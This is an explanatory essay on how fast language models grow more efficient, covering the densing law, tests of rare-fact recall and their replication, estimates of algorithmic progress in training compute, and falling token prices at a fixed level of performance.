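Xiao and colleagues asked how large a model built to a fixed recipe would have to be to match a given model's score. They trained a family of small reference models and compared other developers' models with it. Dividing a model's score by its parameter count would not give a useful measure, because doubling a model's size does not double its score and the smallest models would always rank highest.

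They began with the reference models' loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the tokens that actually come next. Xiao and colleagues measured it on the benchmark questions and fitted this formula:

loss = a · N^(−α) + b · D^(−β)

N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, while a, b, α and β are fitted constants. They then related the benchmark score to the loss with a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

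score = d + c / (1 + exp(γ · (loss − l)))

Here d is the lowest score on the curve, d + c is the highest, l is the loss at which the score is halfway between them, and γ sets the steepness.

To rate another developer's model, they ran both formulas backwards. The sigmoid turns the model's score into a loss, and the loss formula turns that loss into a number of parameters. Many combinations of size and training text produce the same loss, so the amount of text has to stay fixed at some value D₀. The result is the effective parameter size, which is the size of the reference model that would perform equally well:

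effective parameter size = [(loss − b · D₀^(−β)) / a]^(−1/α)

capability density = effective parameter size / actual parameter size

A reference model has a density of 1 by construction.

As an example with invented constants, suppose the curve for a multiple-choice test runs from 25% to 95%, with l = 1 and γ = 4, and a reference model with N billion parameters has a loss of 1.6 · N^(−0.2). A score of 74% then corresponds to a loss of 0.79, which a reference model reaches at 34 billion parameters. If a model with this score has 10 billion parameters, its density is 34/10 = 3.4.

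The calculation turns small differences in score into large differences in effective size. In this example, scoring 76% instead of 74% raises the effective size by a quarter. Scoring 88% instead of 86% doubles it, from 272 billion to 564 billion parameters, because the sigmoid flattens near its ceiling. On an easy test, a few lucky guesses or leaked answers can therefore look like months of progress. Xiao and colleagues expect models to do well on existing benchmarks soon, and they want to keep replacing the tests used in the measure.

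### The trend in density

Xiao and colleagues rated open models released since February 2023, when Meta published Llama-1. They used only base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training to follow instructions. Llama-1 has a density below 0.1. In 2024, Google's Gemma-2-9B and the Chinese model MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3. The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density so far:

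ln(highest density) = 0.0073 · (days since Llama-1) + constant

Density therefore doubles every ln 2 / 0.0073 ≈ 95 days. This early estimate comes from a line fitted to 29 models, with an R² of 0.91. The journal version gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, or about 107 days. Over three years, density would grow about 2,900-fold at the faster rate and 1,250-fold at the slower one.

Comparing two models directly, without the reference curve, gives a similar result. MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B, which had come out 127 days earlier. That reduction is 1.54 halvings, so each took about 82 days. This is only one pair, and examples picked to illustrate fast progress tend to overstate the usual pace. MiniCPM also came from the team behind the densing law, since Tsinghua University lists the series among the group's releases.

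### How far to trust the fit

The line is fitted only to models that set a density record. A series of records can only rise, so a rising line will usually fit it well, and the R² of 0.91 is weak evidence that progress was steady. Records also rise when more developers build models, and *From Parameters to Performance* (2025) describes a surge in new models after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If densities typically differ from the average by a factor of two, the best of 50 models will be about twice as dense as the best of five, even if the average never improves. That could explain about one of the roughly five doublings in the rise from below 0.1 to 3.

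Records are the right thing to track for estimating when a small model could match a large one, but they are a poor guide to a particular developer's next release. On the cybersecurity certification questions in *CyberCertBench* (2026), recent models with 14 to 32 billion parameters came close to much larger models from earlier generations. But Meta's Llama 4 models did no better than Llama 3, and Google's Gemma 3 scored lower on average than Gemma 2.

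The reference curve is another possible source of error. Xiao and colleagues fitted the link between loss and score on models with fewer than 4 billion parameters, and it predicted the scores of two models with tens of billions well. The 2024 record-setters have effective sizes of about 12 and 27 billion, which are within the tested range. If density kept growing at the journal version's rate, a 9-billion-parameter record-setter a year later would have an effective size of about 290 billion. An estimate that large would depend on extrapolation, which the two larger models do little to support.

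The method also assumes that models made by the same process and fully trained have the same density, whatever their size. The team's own results fit this assumption loosely. Llama-3.1-405B was one of the strongest open models of 2024 but not one of the densest, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of optimising training for very large models.

They also rated small models made by pruning a larger one (removing parts of it) or by distillation (training the small model to imitate the larger one). Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the larger model it came from. The researchers suspect that developers trained the others too little. The trend therefore reflects new training runs more than the compression of existing models.

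Contamination is harder to rule out. Benchmark questions circulate online, and a model trained on them scores better than it should. Xiao and colleagues excluded instruction-tuned models partly for this reason, but they acknowledge that many developers now mix instruction data into ordinary training.

Leaked answers are unlikely to explain a model's score on a test published after the model was released. *CogToM* (2026) tests whether models can reason about people's beliefs and intentions. Qwen2.5-7B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024, outscored the older and larger Llama-2-13B and Mixtral 8x7B on it. But the test is bilingual, and Qwen's advantage may partly reflect more training on Chinese text.

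*Small models, big threats* (2026) supports the estimated pace without using a reference curve. It uses leaderboard scores for more than 5,000 open models to track the size needed to pass a fixed score. For a score of 0.35, that size fell about tenfold in a year, or by half every 3.6 months. The size is a percentile across all the models that passed, so it depends less on a single unusual model than the size of the smallest one would. Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, retired it in early 2025, so the year was probably 2024. Contamination could have affected these scores too, because the leaderboard's questions were public.

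### Rare facts do not compress

These benchmarks mostly test skills such as reasoning, along with knowledge that appears often in training text. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, tested models on facts they can know only by storing them. For example, a model can't deduce the year an obscure museum opened. Even if it can tell that the year falls between 1500 and 2025, about 500 possibilities remain, and identifying the right one takes about 9 bits of information.

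A parameter stored as an 8-bit number cannot hold more than 8 bits of information. Estimates of how much factual knowledge models store range from about 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A model that stores 2 bits per parameter could double its density twice before reaching the 8-bit limit, which would take seven months at the densing law's rate.

Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity, drawing on an AI model, the public database Wikidata and records of computer scientists' publications. The test set covers 100 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, released between September 2023 and June 2026. Li fitted their accuracy to size and release date:

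accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · log₁₀(N) + β₂ · months

Accuracy rose by 0.149, or about 15 percentage points, with each tenfold increase in parameters. If the densing law applied, a model would do as well as one twice its size released 3.5 months earlier. Accuracy at a fixed size would then rise by 0.149 · log₁₀(2) / 3.5 ≈ 0.0129 a month, or more than 15 points a year. The measured rise was 0.0013 a month (95% confidence interval −0.0004 to 0.0033), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Newer models recalled more facts, but they were also larger.

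The result is consistent with slow progress. Taken at face value, a rise of 0.0013 a month means that the size needed for a given level of recall halves in a little under three years. Even the upper end of the interval implies a halving in about 13 months, still far slower than 3.5 months.

### The replication

Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan (2026), in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, reran an earlier version of the analysis with Li's code and found two serious faults. That version subtracted a point for each wrong answer. The paper stated that a model's score on a tier could be negative, but the code raised negative scores to zero, which inflated the scores of small models because they guess more. Sturgeon and Chan also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, including a quarter of the questions about researchers, many of whom share a name with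 someone else in the field.

The faults badly distorted the paper's best-known numbers, its estimates of the size of closed models. Correcting both faults cut the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion, and Sturgeon and Chan warn against trusting even the new figure.

The finding about the densing law held up when Sturgeon and Chan varied the regression. They adjusted for each developer and each model family. They also excluded the reasoning versions of models, excluded the open models that Li had used to sort questions by difficulty, and used scores with and without the floor at zero. The time effect was always within 0.004 per month of zero.

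Li has since dropped the penalty for wrong answers and removed 89 faulty questions, and the 0.0013 comes from this corrected version. Without a penalty, declining to answer scores the same as knowing nothing, so newer models could appear ignorant because they are more cautious. However, the older scoring, which rewarded declining over guessing wrongly, gave a time effect of −0.0010 a month. If caution were hiding a large improvement, the older scoring should have revealed it.

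Li says the result falsifies the densing law. Sturgeon and Chan reply that Xiao and colleagues never meant the law to cover the recall of rare facts, and that scores on skill benchmarks at a fixed size have often improved dramatically. They also have doubts about the densing study, including its small in-house reference models and lack of controls, but they list these objections without developing them.

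The two findings are compatible if a model uses some of its parameters for skills and others for facts, as Li proposes. In a hypothetical model, 40 billion parameters hold skills and 60 billion hold rare facts. If only the skills compress, at the densing rate, an equivalent model needs about 64 billion parameters after a year, compared with 9 billion if everything compressed. The facts put a floor under model size, as the price of coal did under the cost of coal power. Any sizeable share for facts produces a floor. Benchmarks that don't test rare facts won't reveal it, because a developer can leave those facts out of a small model without lowering its score.

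### Total and active parameters

The calculations so far have treated a model's size as a single number, but many recent models have both a total and an active parameter count. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a selection mechanism activates only some of them for each input. *The novelty exposed* (2026) explains that such a model can hold more parameters than it uses at any one time. *From Parameters to Performance* reports that releases of these models rose sharply after Mixtral 8x7B appeared in December 2023.

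A model's total number of parameters determines how much memory it needs, while its number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic it does per token. A model with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters does about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary 37-billion-parameter model, but takes up 18 times as much memory.

The rate of densing depends heavily on whether we count total or active parameters. Mixtral 8x7B has 47 billion parameters in total and about 13 billion active ones. Qwen2.5-7B, released about nine months later, has 7.6 billion parameters and beat it on *CogToM*. If we count total parameters, the required size halved in 3.4 months or less, which agrees closely with the densing law. If we count active parameters, the data only show that it halved in a year or less. This comparison covers one pair of models on one test, so it cannot settle the rate.

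Total parameters seem to matter more than active ones for recalling facts. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, Li found that total parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy and active parameters 41%. Sturgeon and Chan think part of this gap is an artefact, because most of the active counts fall in a narrow range of 10 to 40 billion. When they estimated each count from a model's accuracy, the typical error was a factor of 1.49 for total parameters and 1.69 for active ones. But they agree that the total matters more. A mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion total parameters recalls about as many facts as an ordinary model of that size.

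Using active parameters in the regression also makes recall accuracy appear to rise over time, by 0.0084 a month, about two thirds of what the densing law predicts. Li attributes this to the growing share of mixture-of-experts models among new releases. These models store extra facts in experts that stay idle for most tokens, so a change in design looks like an improvement in how well each parameter stores facts.

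### Reasoning tokens

A parameter count also leaves out how much text a model writes to reach its answer, and reasoning models write long chains of intermediate steps first. At two operations per parameter per token, a 7-billion-parameter model that writes 5,000 tokens performs about 7 × 10¹³ FLOP, while a 70-billion-parameter model that answers in 300 tokens performs 4.2 × 10¹³. If the two get the same score, the smaller model is ten times as dense but does about 1.7 times as much arithmetic.

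Xiao and colleagues avoided the problem by testing base models with simple prompts. They suggest that future work measure density by computation instead, dividing the FLOP a reference model would need for the same performance by the FLOP the model uses. This would be a better measure for reasoning models, whose early gains came more from writing longer chains of reasoning than from the extra training that taught them to. It would also count only the parameters a mixture-of-experts model activates, though the model would still need enough memory for all of them.

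Reasoning helps much less with factual recall. Li compared 30 models with and without it and found an average gain of 2.3 percentage points, with 18 models improving. The benefit was largest on moderately obscure questions and disappeared on the most obscure ones. Longer reasoning may help a model retrieve facts it has stored, but it can't supply missing ones.

### Evidence since April 2025

The journal version's data end in April 2025, and the main later evidence comes from other methods. Li collected the scores developers published for their open models on four standard benchmarks and fitted them to model size and release date, as in the test of rare facts. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, GPQA Diamond contains difficult science questions, and SimpleQA asks short factual questions.

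Converting a monthly gain into a halving time requires knowing how much scores on the same test rise with model size. The last column therefore gives the number of points that a tenfold increase in size would have to add for the trend to match a halving every 3.5 months.

| Benchmark | Models | Points gained per month at a fixed size | Points per tenfold size needed to match the densing law |
|---|---|---|---|
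| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 | 23 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 | 9.5 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 | 6.7 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | 0.03 | 0.3 |

If a tenfold increase in size adds more points than the figure in the last column, the required size is halving more slowly than the law predicts. For example, if it adds 12 points on MMLU, the halving time is about six months.

The ranking agrees with Li's distinction between skills and facts. At a fixed size, scores improved fastest on the science questions, which demand the most reasoning, and barely improved on the purely factual test. Reasoning models probably account for part of the gain on GPQA Diamond, so the trend mixes better use of parameters with more computation per answer. Developers reported these figures themselves and choose which scores to publish. The figures rarely include small models.

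Estimates of the halving time therefore depend on the test, the period and the models:

| Evidence | What it compares | Time for the required size to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, early version | Records among 29 base models | 95 days |
| Xiao and colleagues, journal version | Records among models up to April 2025 | 3.5 months |
| MiniCPM and Mistral 7B | One pair of models | 82 days |
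| *Small models, big threats* | Leaderboard scores of over 5,000 models | 3.6 months |
| *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* | Recall of rare facts at a fixed size | About 33 months, and no faster than 13 |

The first four estimates agree closely, but they share much of their evidence. All cover roughly the same years and rely on public benchmarks, which may have been in the training data of popular open models.

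### Was it the calendar or the money?

Xiao and colleagues also looked for a change in the trend when ChatGPT came out, using MMLU alone to rate models going back to GPT-3 in 2020. Before ChatGPT, the logarithm of the highest density rose by 0.0048 a day, doubling density every 144 days. Afterwards it rose by 0.0073 a day, about 50% faster. They credit the acceleration partly to the investment that followed ChatGPT and partly to good small open models, which let researchers with modest computing resources take part.

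A pure time trend doesn't predict an acceleration. Extending the earlier rate for two years after ChatGPT would have underestimated density about sixfold. An experience curve can explain the change if cumulative effort began to grow about 50% faster, but the available proxies give conflicting evidence on whether it did. Frontier training compute grew steadily, which implies no acceleration, while sales of AI computing power imply a burst in 2023 followed by a slowdown.

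The increase from 95 to 107 days between versions of the study is consistent with a slowdown, but it is small, and the later version covers a different set of models.

The acceleration is uncertain. The earlier rate depends on one benchmark and on a period with few comparable models, and the researchers chose the date of the break already knowing that ChatGPT had mattered. Before 2023, most developers were trying to build the strongest model they could, and few had millions of users to serve. Once running models became a major expense, they had a reason to make small models better. Density could therefore have risen faster because developers started aiming for it, even if their methods were improving no faster than before.

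The easiest way to increase density is to train a small model on more text. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion, which its developers also cleaned more carefully. Xiao and colleagues identify growth in the quantity and quality of data as a main cause of the trend. For a 7-billion-parameter model, going from 1.4 trillion to 15 trillion tokens raises training compute from 5.9 × 10²² to 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Cutting parameters tenfold while training on ten times as much text leaves training compute unchanged, so higher density does not by itself mean more efficient training.

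Sturgeon and Chan ask whether the densing law could result simply from training smaller models with ever more compute. The loss formula suggests that this can explain only part of a long trend. More text shrinks the term b · D^(−β) towards zero but does not change a · N^(−α), which depends on the number of parameters. Once a small model has learned almost all it can from more text of the same quality, density can rise only through better data or better methods, which lower the constants.

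Xiao and colleagues expect the trend to continue for a long time because AI's usefulness will keep attracting investment, and they think it could speed up if models begin to do research on their own. They therefore attribute the trend to effort, although their fitted formula contains only the date.

Research agents are doing a growing amount of work at OpenAI, which offers a possible test of whether density improves with time or with research effort. If effort drives progress and other developers follow OpenAI, the doubling time of the record density on fresh skill benchmarks should fall below 3.5 months. If it stays the same, either time predicts density better than effort does, or research is limited by computing power, which agents cannot replace.

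## Training compute for a fixed level of performance

Denser models do not always take less compute to train, so researchers estimate training efficiency separately. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If two models get the same score and the newer one took half as many FLOP to train, efficiency has doubled, regardless of the models' sizes.

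*The Closing Window* (2026) reports estimates that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Over three years, a 3-fold annual decline would reduce the compute for a training run to 1/27 of the original amount, and a 60-fold decline would reduce it to about 1/200,000. The estimates differ this much partly because the highest ones track the least compute needed to match a score that another developer has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first.

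### A scaling law with a date in it

The usual starting point is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They collected more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. Each evaluation measured how well a model predicted a fixed body of English text, either Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection. They used the same kind of loss formula as the densing-law study, but made each term shrink with the calendar:

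loss = A · N^(−α) · exp(−a · t) + B · D^(−β) · exp(−b · t)

N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and t is the time in years since a reference date. With the same N and D, a model one year newer performs as if it had exp(a/α) times as many parameters and exp(b/β) times as many training tokens. Compute is 6 · N · D, so the two gains multiply. If better methods double the effective parameters every 24 months and the effective tokens every 12, effective compute doubles every 8 months.

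Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula, testing each by how well it predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, a fall of about 2.7-fold a year. Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold saving, though no comparison in their data shows a saving close to that size. Over the same period, the compute developers used grew about a million-fold.

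An earlier study of image recognition used the same approach and found a halving time of nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25 months, according to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress*. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) pools the two estimates with others. Any flaw in the shared method would affect both estimates, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent methods would be.

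### Why the interval is so wide

The preprint gave a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months for the time it takes the required compute to halve. In the conference version, Ho and colleagues pooled the results of all the formulas they compared, and the interval widened to about 2 to 22 months, which is equivalent to a 1.5-fold to 64-fold fall in compute each year. The preferred formula alone still gave a fairly narrow range, so most of the extra width comes from uncertainty about which formula to use.

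The formulas are hard to tell apart because newer models also used more compute, which is Sahal's problem again. Suppose, for simplicity, that loss depends only on the amount of text, and that developers use e times (about 2.7 times) as much text each year. The loss then falls at a rate of β + b a year, and the data determine only that sum. If the sum is 0.10, β could be 0.04 and b 0.06, so that efficiency improves 4.5-fold a year, or β could be 0.08 and b 0.02, so that it improves 1.3-fold. Real developers did not all scale up at the same rate, so the data contain some information about the separate values of β and b, but not much.

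Developers also choose how much compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows that this can bias the estimate in either direction. A company with better methods might train on less text because it is already ahead, which would make the estimate understate the effect of text and overstate progress over time. Companies with the best methods might instead have the most text, which would have the opposite effect. In Whitfill's simulations with true progress of 45% a year, the fitted rate was 93% in an example of the first case and 16.5% in an example of the second.

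Controlled experiments give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues estimated 0.04. Whitfill tentatively concludes that Ho and colleagues may have overstated the rate of progress about ninefold, which would reduce a 2.7-fold yearly gain to about 12%. He warns that the two values could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data.

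### Epoch AI's sixfold estimate

One way to separate compute from better methods is to compare models that a developer trained by the same recipe at different sizes. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with a capabilities index. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models, much as chess ratings can rank both players and puzzles. They then assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

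capability = k · ln(training FLOP) + b

Models in a family that share a recipe have the same b, so the slope of their capability against log compute gives k. Once k is known, each model's b measures the quality of its methods and data. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year and k averaged 0.168, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 each year (exp(0.297/0.168)).

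Only three model families had enough data, all from Meta and with four models each. Llama and Llama 2 imply that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls 5-fold and 4-fold a year, respectively, but Llama 3.1 implies a 20-fold fall. The researchers are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Allowing for statistical error within each family, the estimates range from no improvement to a 50-fold fall a year.

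The index rose by about 0.55 a year at the frontier, and would have risen by an estimated 0.3 a year with training compute held constant. Better methods and data therefore account for a little over half of frontier progress.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give compute a much larger role, attributing 80% to 90% of frontier performance to it. They related the MMLU-Pro scores of 809 models to training compute, release period and developer. Between early 2023 and late 2024, progress shared by all developers cut the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold, or roughly 3.5-fold a year, while the training compute of the best-scoring model rose almost 5,000-fold.

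The disagreement is probably due in part to the data ending in March 2025, when the top model was GPT-4.5. OpenAI had made that model very large but had not trained it to reason at length. GPT-5, which succeeded it later that year, used less training compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. A study that ended with GPT-5 would probably have attributed more of the improvement to methods.

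### Catching up to an existing level

Mertens and colleagues found much faster progress below the frontier. The least training compute a major developer used to reach a score of 15%, adjusted for guessing, fell 50-fold. When smaller developers are included, it fell close to 8,000-fold. If both declines took the 26 months from January 2023 to March 2025, they average about 6-fold and 63-fold a year.

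The claim that the training compute needed to catch up to a given level of performance falls about 60-fold each year comes from an analysis that a researcher posted on an online forum in 2025. It covered models from 2023 to 2025 and measured performance by an average of ten benchmarks. For each score, the researcher found the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The median rate of decline across scores was 16-fold a year, while an average that gave more weight to the scores the researcher trusted was 57-fold.

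These lines are based on very few models. The estimated yearly fall in training compute is 30,000-fold at one score level and about 2-fold at another. In an extreme case cited by Epoch AI, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month after Grok 4's release with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated to a year, that is a 244-million-fold fall.

A critic on the forum argued that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B had driven the result, since their developers were widely believed to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. The researcher reran the analysis without them and got a weighted average of 44-fold and a median of 16-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. The two had similar expectations. The critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold over the following year for one recent score, and the researcher's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

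As with density, the efficiency record rises when more developers train models. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for developer and date, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If that spread follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the most efficient of 50 models will typically be about five times as efficient as the best of five.

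Unlike the first developer, followers also know that the target is possible. They may learn part of the method from published research, and they can train on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Training both models took 103% of the teacher's compute, so the 33-fold saving applies only once the teacher exists.

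The best-known recent case is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took 2.8 million GPU hours to train, whereas Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, which gives these figures, attributes the difference to DeepSeek's design and its use of lower-precision arithmetic. The 11-fold gap overstates general progress if, as one critic argues, Llama was an inefficient model to compare against.

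Catch-up therefore depends on training the leaders have already done. If they stopped training larger models, followers could still reach existing performance levels with less and less compute, but they would soon run out of new teacher models and new targets. A 16-fold or 60-fold rate is a poor guide to how much compute the next frontier model will need.

### Few methods, large runs

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used ablations to investigate which inventions saved compute, which averages across hundreds of models cannot show. An ablation changes one component of a model at a time and measures the change in compute needed to reach the same loss. Most changes since 2017 reduced the compute needed by less than 2-fold. Together, all the improvements tested, including the move to the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language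 models, reduced it 7.9-fold in small models. Multiplying the separate savings would have predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, so combining the claims of individual papers exaggerates progress.

Adding estimates from other studies for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs brought the total to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing savings appear only in large training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates this with a hypothetical method that cuts compute 2-fold in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and 1,000-fold in a run of 10²⁵.

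The Transformer behaves somewhat like this. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design it replaced, at several sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolated to runs of about 10²² FLOP, the 2023 level on their trend, and estimated that the Transformer would need 352 times less compute.

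A second change also matters more at scale. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Correcting the balance cut the compute needed for the same performance 3.7-fold. All the changes together cut it 3,360-fold, or about 2.1-fold a year since 2012, and these two account for 88% of the logarithm of that total.

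The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, so the estimate extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond them. Few researchers have tried to scale LSTMs well, and a better recipe might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference in scaling by 25% in either direction, the two large changes still accounted for most of the total.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the yearly trend comes from growing compute budgets. A series of ever-larger Transformers with the same design gains about 63% in efficiency a year relative to an LSTM, but nothing relative to an ordinary Transformer. They estimate that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, which implies that each doubling of compute cuts the FLOP needed, relative to an LSTM, by about 21%.

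That figure resembles a learning rate, but it depends on the size of the current run, not on accumulated experience, so it is closer to Goddard's formula for economies of scale than to Wright's law. The growing saving also doesn't help a developer with a small budget. Once everyone uses Transformers, their growing advantage over LSTMs does not reduce the compute needed to reach the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, because that advantage is measured against an enormous LSTM that nobody has trained.

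### Better algorithms or better data

Byrnes (2026) goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He estimates that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning method have raised efficiency less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He says he has no experience training language models, and he relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues. He also questions a claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency was improving about 4-fold a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. Byrnes suspects that some of the claimed improvement is double counting. For example, a company that buys more chips may lose efficiency because the chips have to communicate more. If it then fixes the problem, it might record the fix as algorithmic progress even though it has only recovered the lost efficiency.

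Several replies challenged the estimate:

- A commenter listed more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimiser called Muon that the commenter valued at about 2-fold by itself. One of Gundlach's co-authors answered that these were outside the study, which covered innovations only up to early 2023.
- The same commenter showed that large training runs had used between 30% and 55% of their chips' peak speed since 2019, with no strong trend. Byrnes accepted this and rewrote his account of hardware optimisation.
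- Another reader argued that training models to reason should count as efficiency, since it lets a small model match a larger one. Byrnes agrees that it matters but puts it in a separate category.
- A third pointed out that the data behind the 8-month estimate include many models of different sizes from the same years, which should help to separate compute from methods. The reader added that the correlation still makes the results very noisy.

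The replies make 10-fold look low for the whole period to 2026. They do less to weaken his argument about the 8-month figure, which covers the years to 2023.

Byrnes credits better training data with much of the recent gains, following Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Llama 2 but performs far better, which he attributes to text and exercises chosen to teach the skills that benchmarks test. He offers no measurements, but suggests testing this by training old and new designs on both old and new data with the same compute.

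Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran almost that experiment, using model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data cut the compute needed for the same performance 12-fold, and better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold over six years (1.57-fold a year), less than the 44-fold expected from multiplying the two. Most of the text collections come from the same web archive, so this kind of progress uses up a limited stock. The tests also covered only small models on fairly easy questions. Large models may gain less from careful selection because they have room to learn from poorer text.

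Better training data explains some estimates more than others. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict fixed collections of ordinary text, and training on exam-style exercises helps little with that. The index and the catch-up studies use benchmarks, where such training directly raises scores. Their higher rates should therefore include more progress in data, and would overstate progress on tasks that models have not been prepared for.

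Companies also buy better data. Millidge estimates that Scale AI and Surge AI, two suppliers of training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from AI developers. Progress from better data seems more likely to depend on spending than on the passage of time.

### Steady progress, jumps or compute

The estimates differ in what they hold fixed and which models they compare.

| Estimate | What it compares | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
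|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on fixed text, all models | 2012–2023 | About 3-fold (1.5 to 64) |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capability index, frontier models | 2023–2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, progress shared by all developers | 2023–2024 | About 3.5-fold |
| Forum analysis | Cheapest model to reach an existing score | 2023–2025 | 16-fold or 57-fold |
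| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions, extrapolated to large runs | 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Patel and Han | Small models with public recipes and data | 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold |

Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 study and the index, reviewed most of this evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was a 10-fold gain in efficiency a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, including the training that teaches models to reason. He doubts that new algorithms alone could produce that rate. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so 10-fold a year would imply a million-fold gain between two models with broadly similar designs. He thinks better data and methods that work best at scale explain much of the gain, though he is not sure they are enough to account for his estimate.

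There is little evidence for a constant yearly rate of improvement. Ho and colleagues tested for a change of pace at the start of each year from 2016 to 2020 and found a pronounced one only in 2017, the year of the Transformer, though they could not detect smaller changes with their data. The capabilities index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. That is weak evidence by itself, because the test that found this acceleration also found one in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

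Reasoning models look like another jump in training efficiency. GPT-5 scored 0.56 higher on the index than GPT-4.5, released about five months earlier. With k at 0.168, GPT-4.5 would have needed about 28 times as much training compute to make the same gain, yet GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 did. This comparison overstates the saving, because a reasoning model does more computation each time it answers, which the index does not count.

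GPT-5 is also evidence against the idea that efficiency depends only on the size of the training run. The Transformer's growing advantage can explain much of the trend up to 2023, when runs were growing quickly, but it can't explain a large gain from a smaller run. Spending on data and experiments could explain that gain, and the compute of the final run includes neither.

A few large jumps on top of steady gains from better data fit this record better than a smooth exponential. If training runs stopped growing, a time trend would still predict that required compute would fall 3-fold to 6-fold each year. Gundlach and colleagues' account implies a much smaller fall, at least until someone finds another change as large as the Transformer.

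## Price for a fixed level of performance

Developers sell access to their models by the million tokens, so a language model has a unit price, like a solar panel. Price per token is therefore closer to what Wright and his successors studied than parameter counts or training compute are. Buyers pay one rate for input tokens, the text sent to a model, and a higher rate for output tokens, the text it generates.

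Token prices are a poor measure of progress unless researchers hold something else fixed. Some track the cheapest model that reaches a given test score, and others track a segment of the market. Their estimates of the yearly price decline range from 1.2-fold to 900-fold.

### The cheapest model that passes

*Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, tracks the price of the cheapest model in each month that scored at least 42 on MMLU. In November 2021 only GPT-3 qualified, at $60 per million tokens. Three years later the cheapest was Llama 3.2 3B, at $0.06, so the price had fallen 1,000-fold, or tenfold a year. Appenzeller thought the decline might slow, because some of the savings came from changes that may be hard to repeat, such as running models on 4-bit instead of 16-bit numbers.

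Epoch AI applied the same idea to six benchmarks. For each model that set a new best score, Epoch listed the later models that matched that score at a lower price than any before them, and fitted an exponential to their prices. It calculated prices using three input tokens for each output token. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell 40-fold a year.

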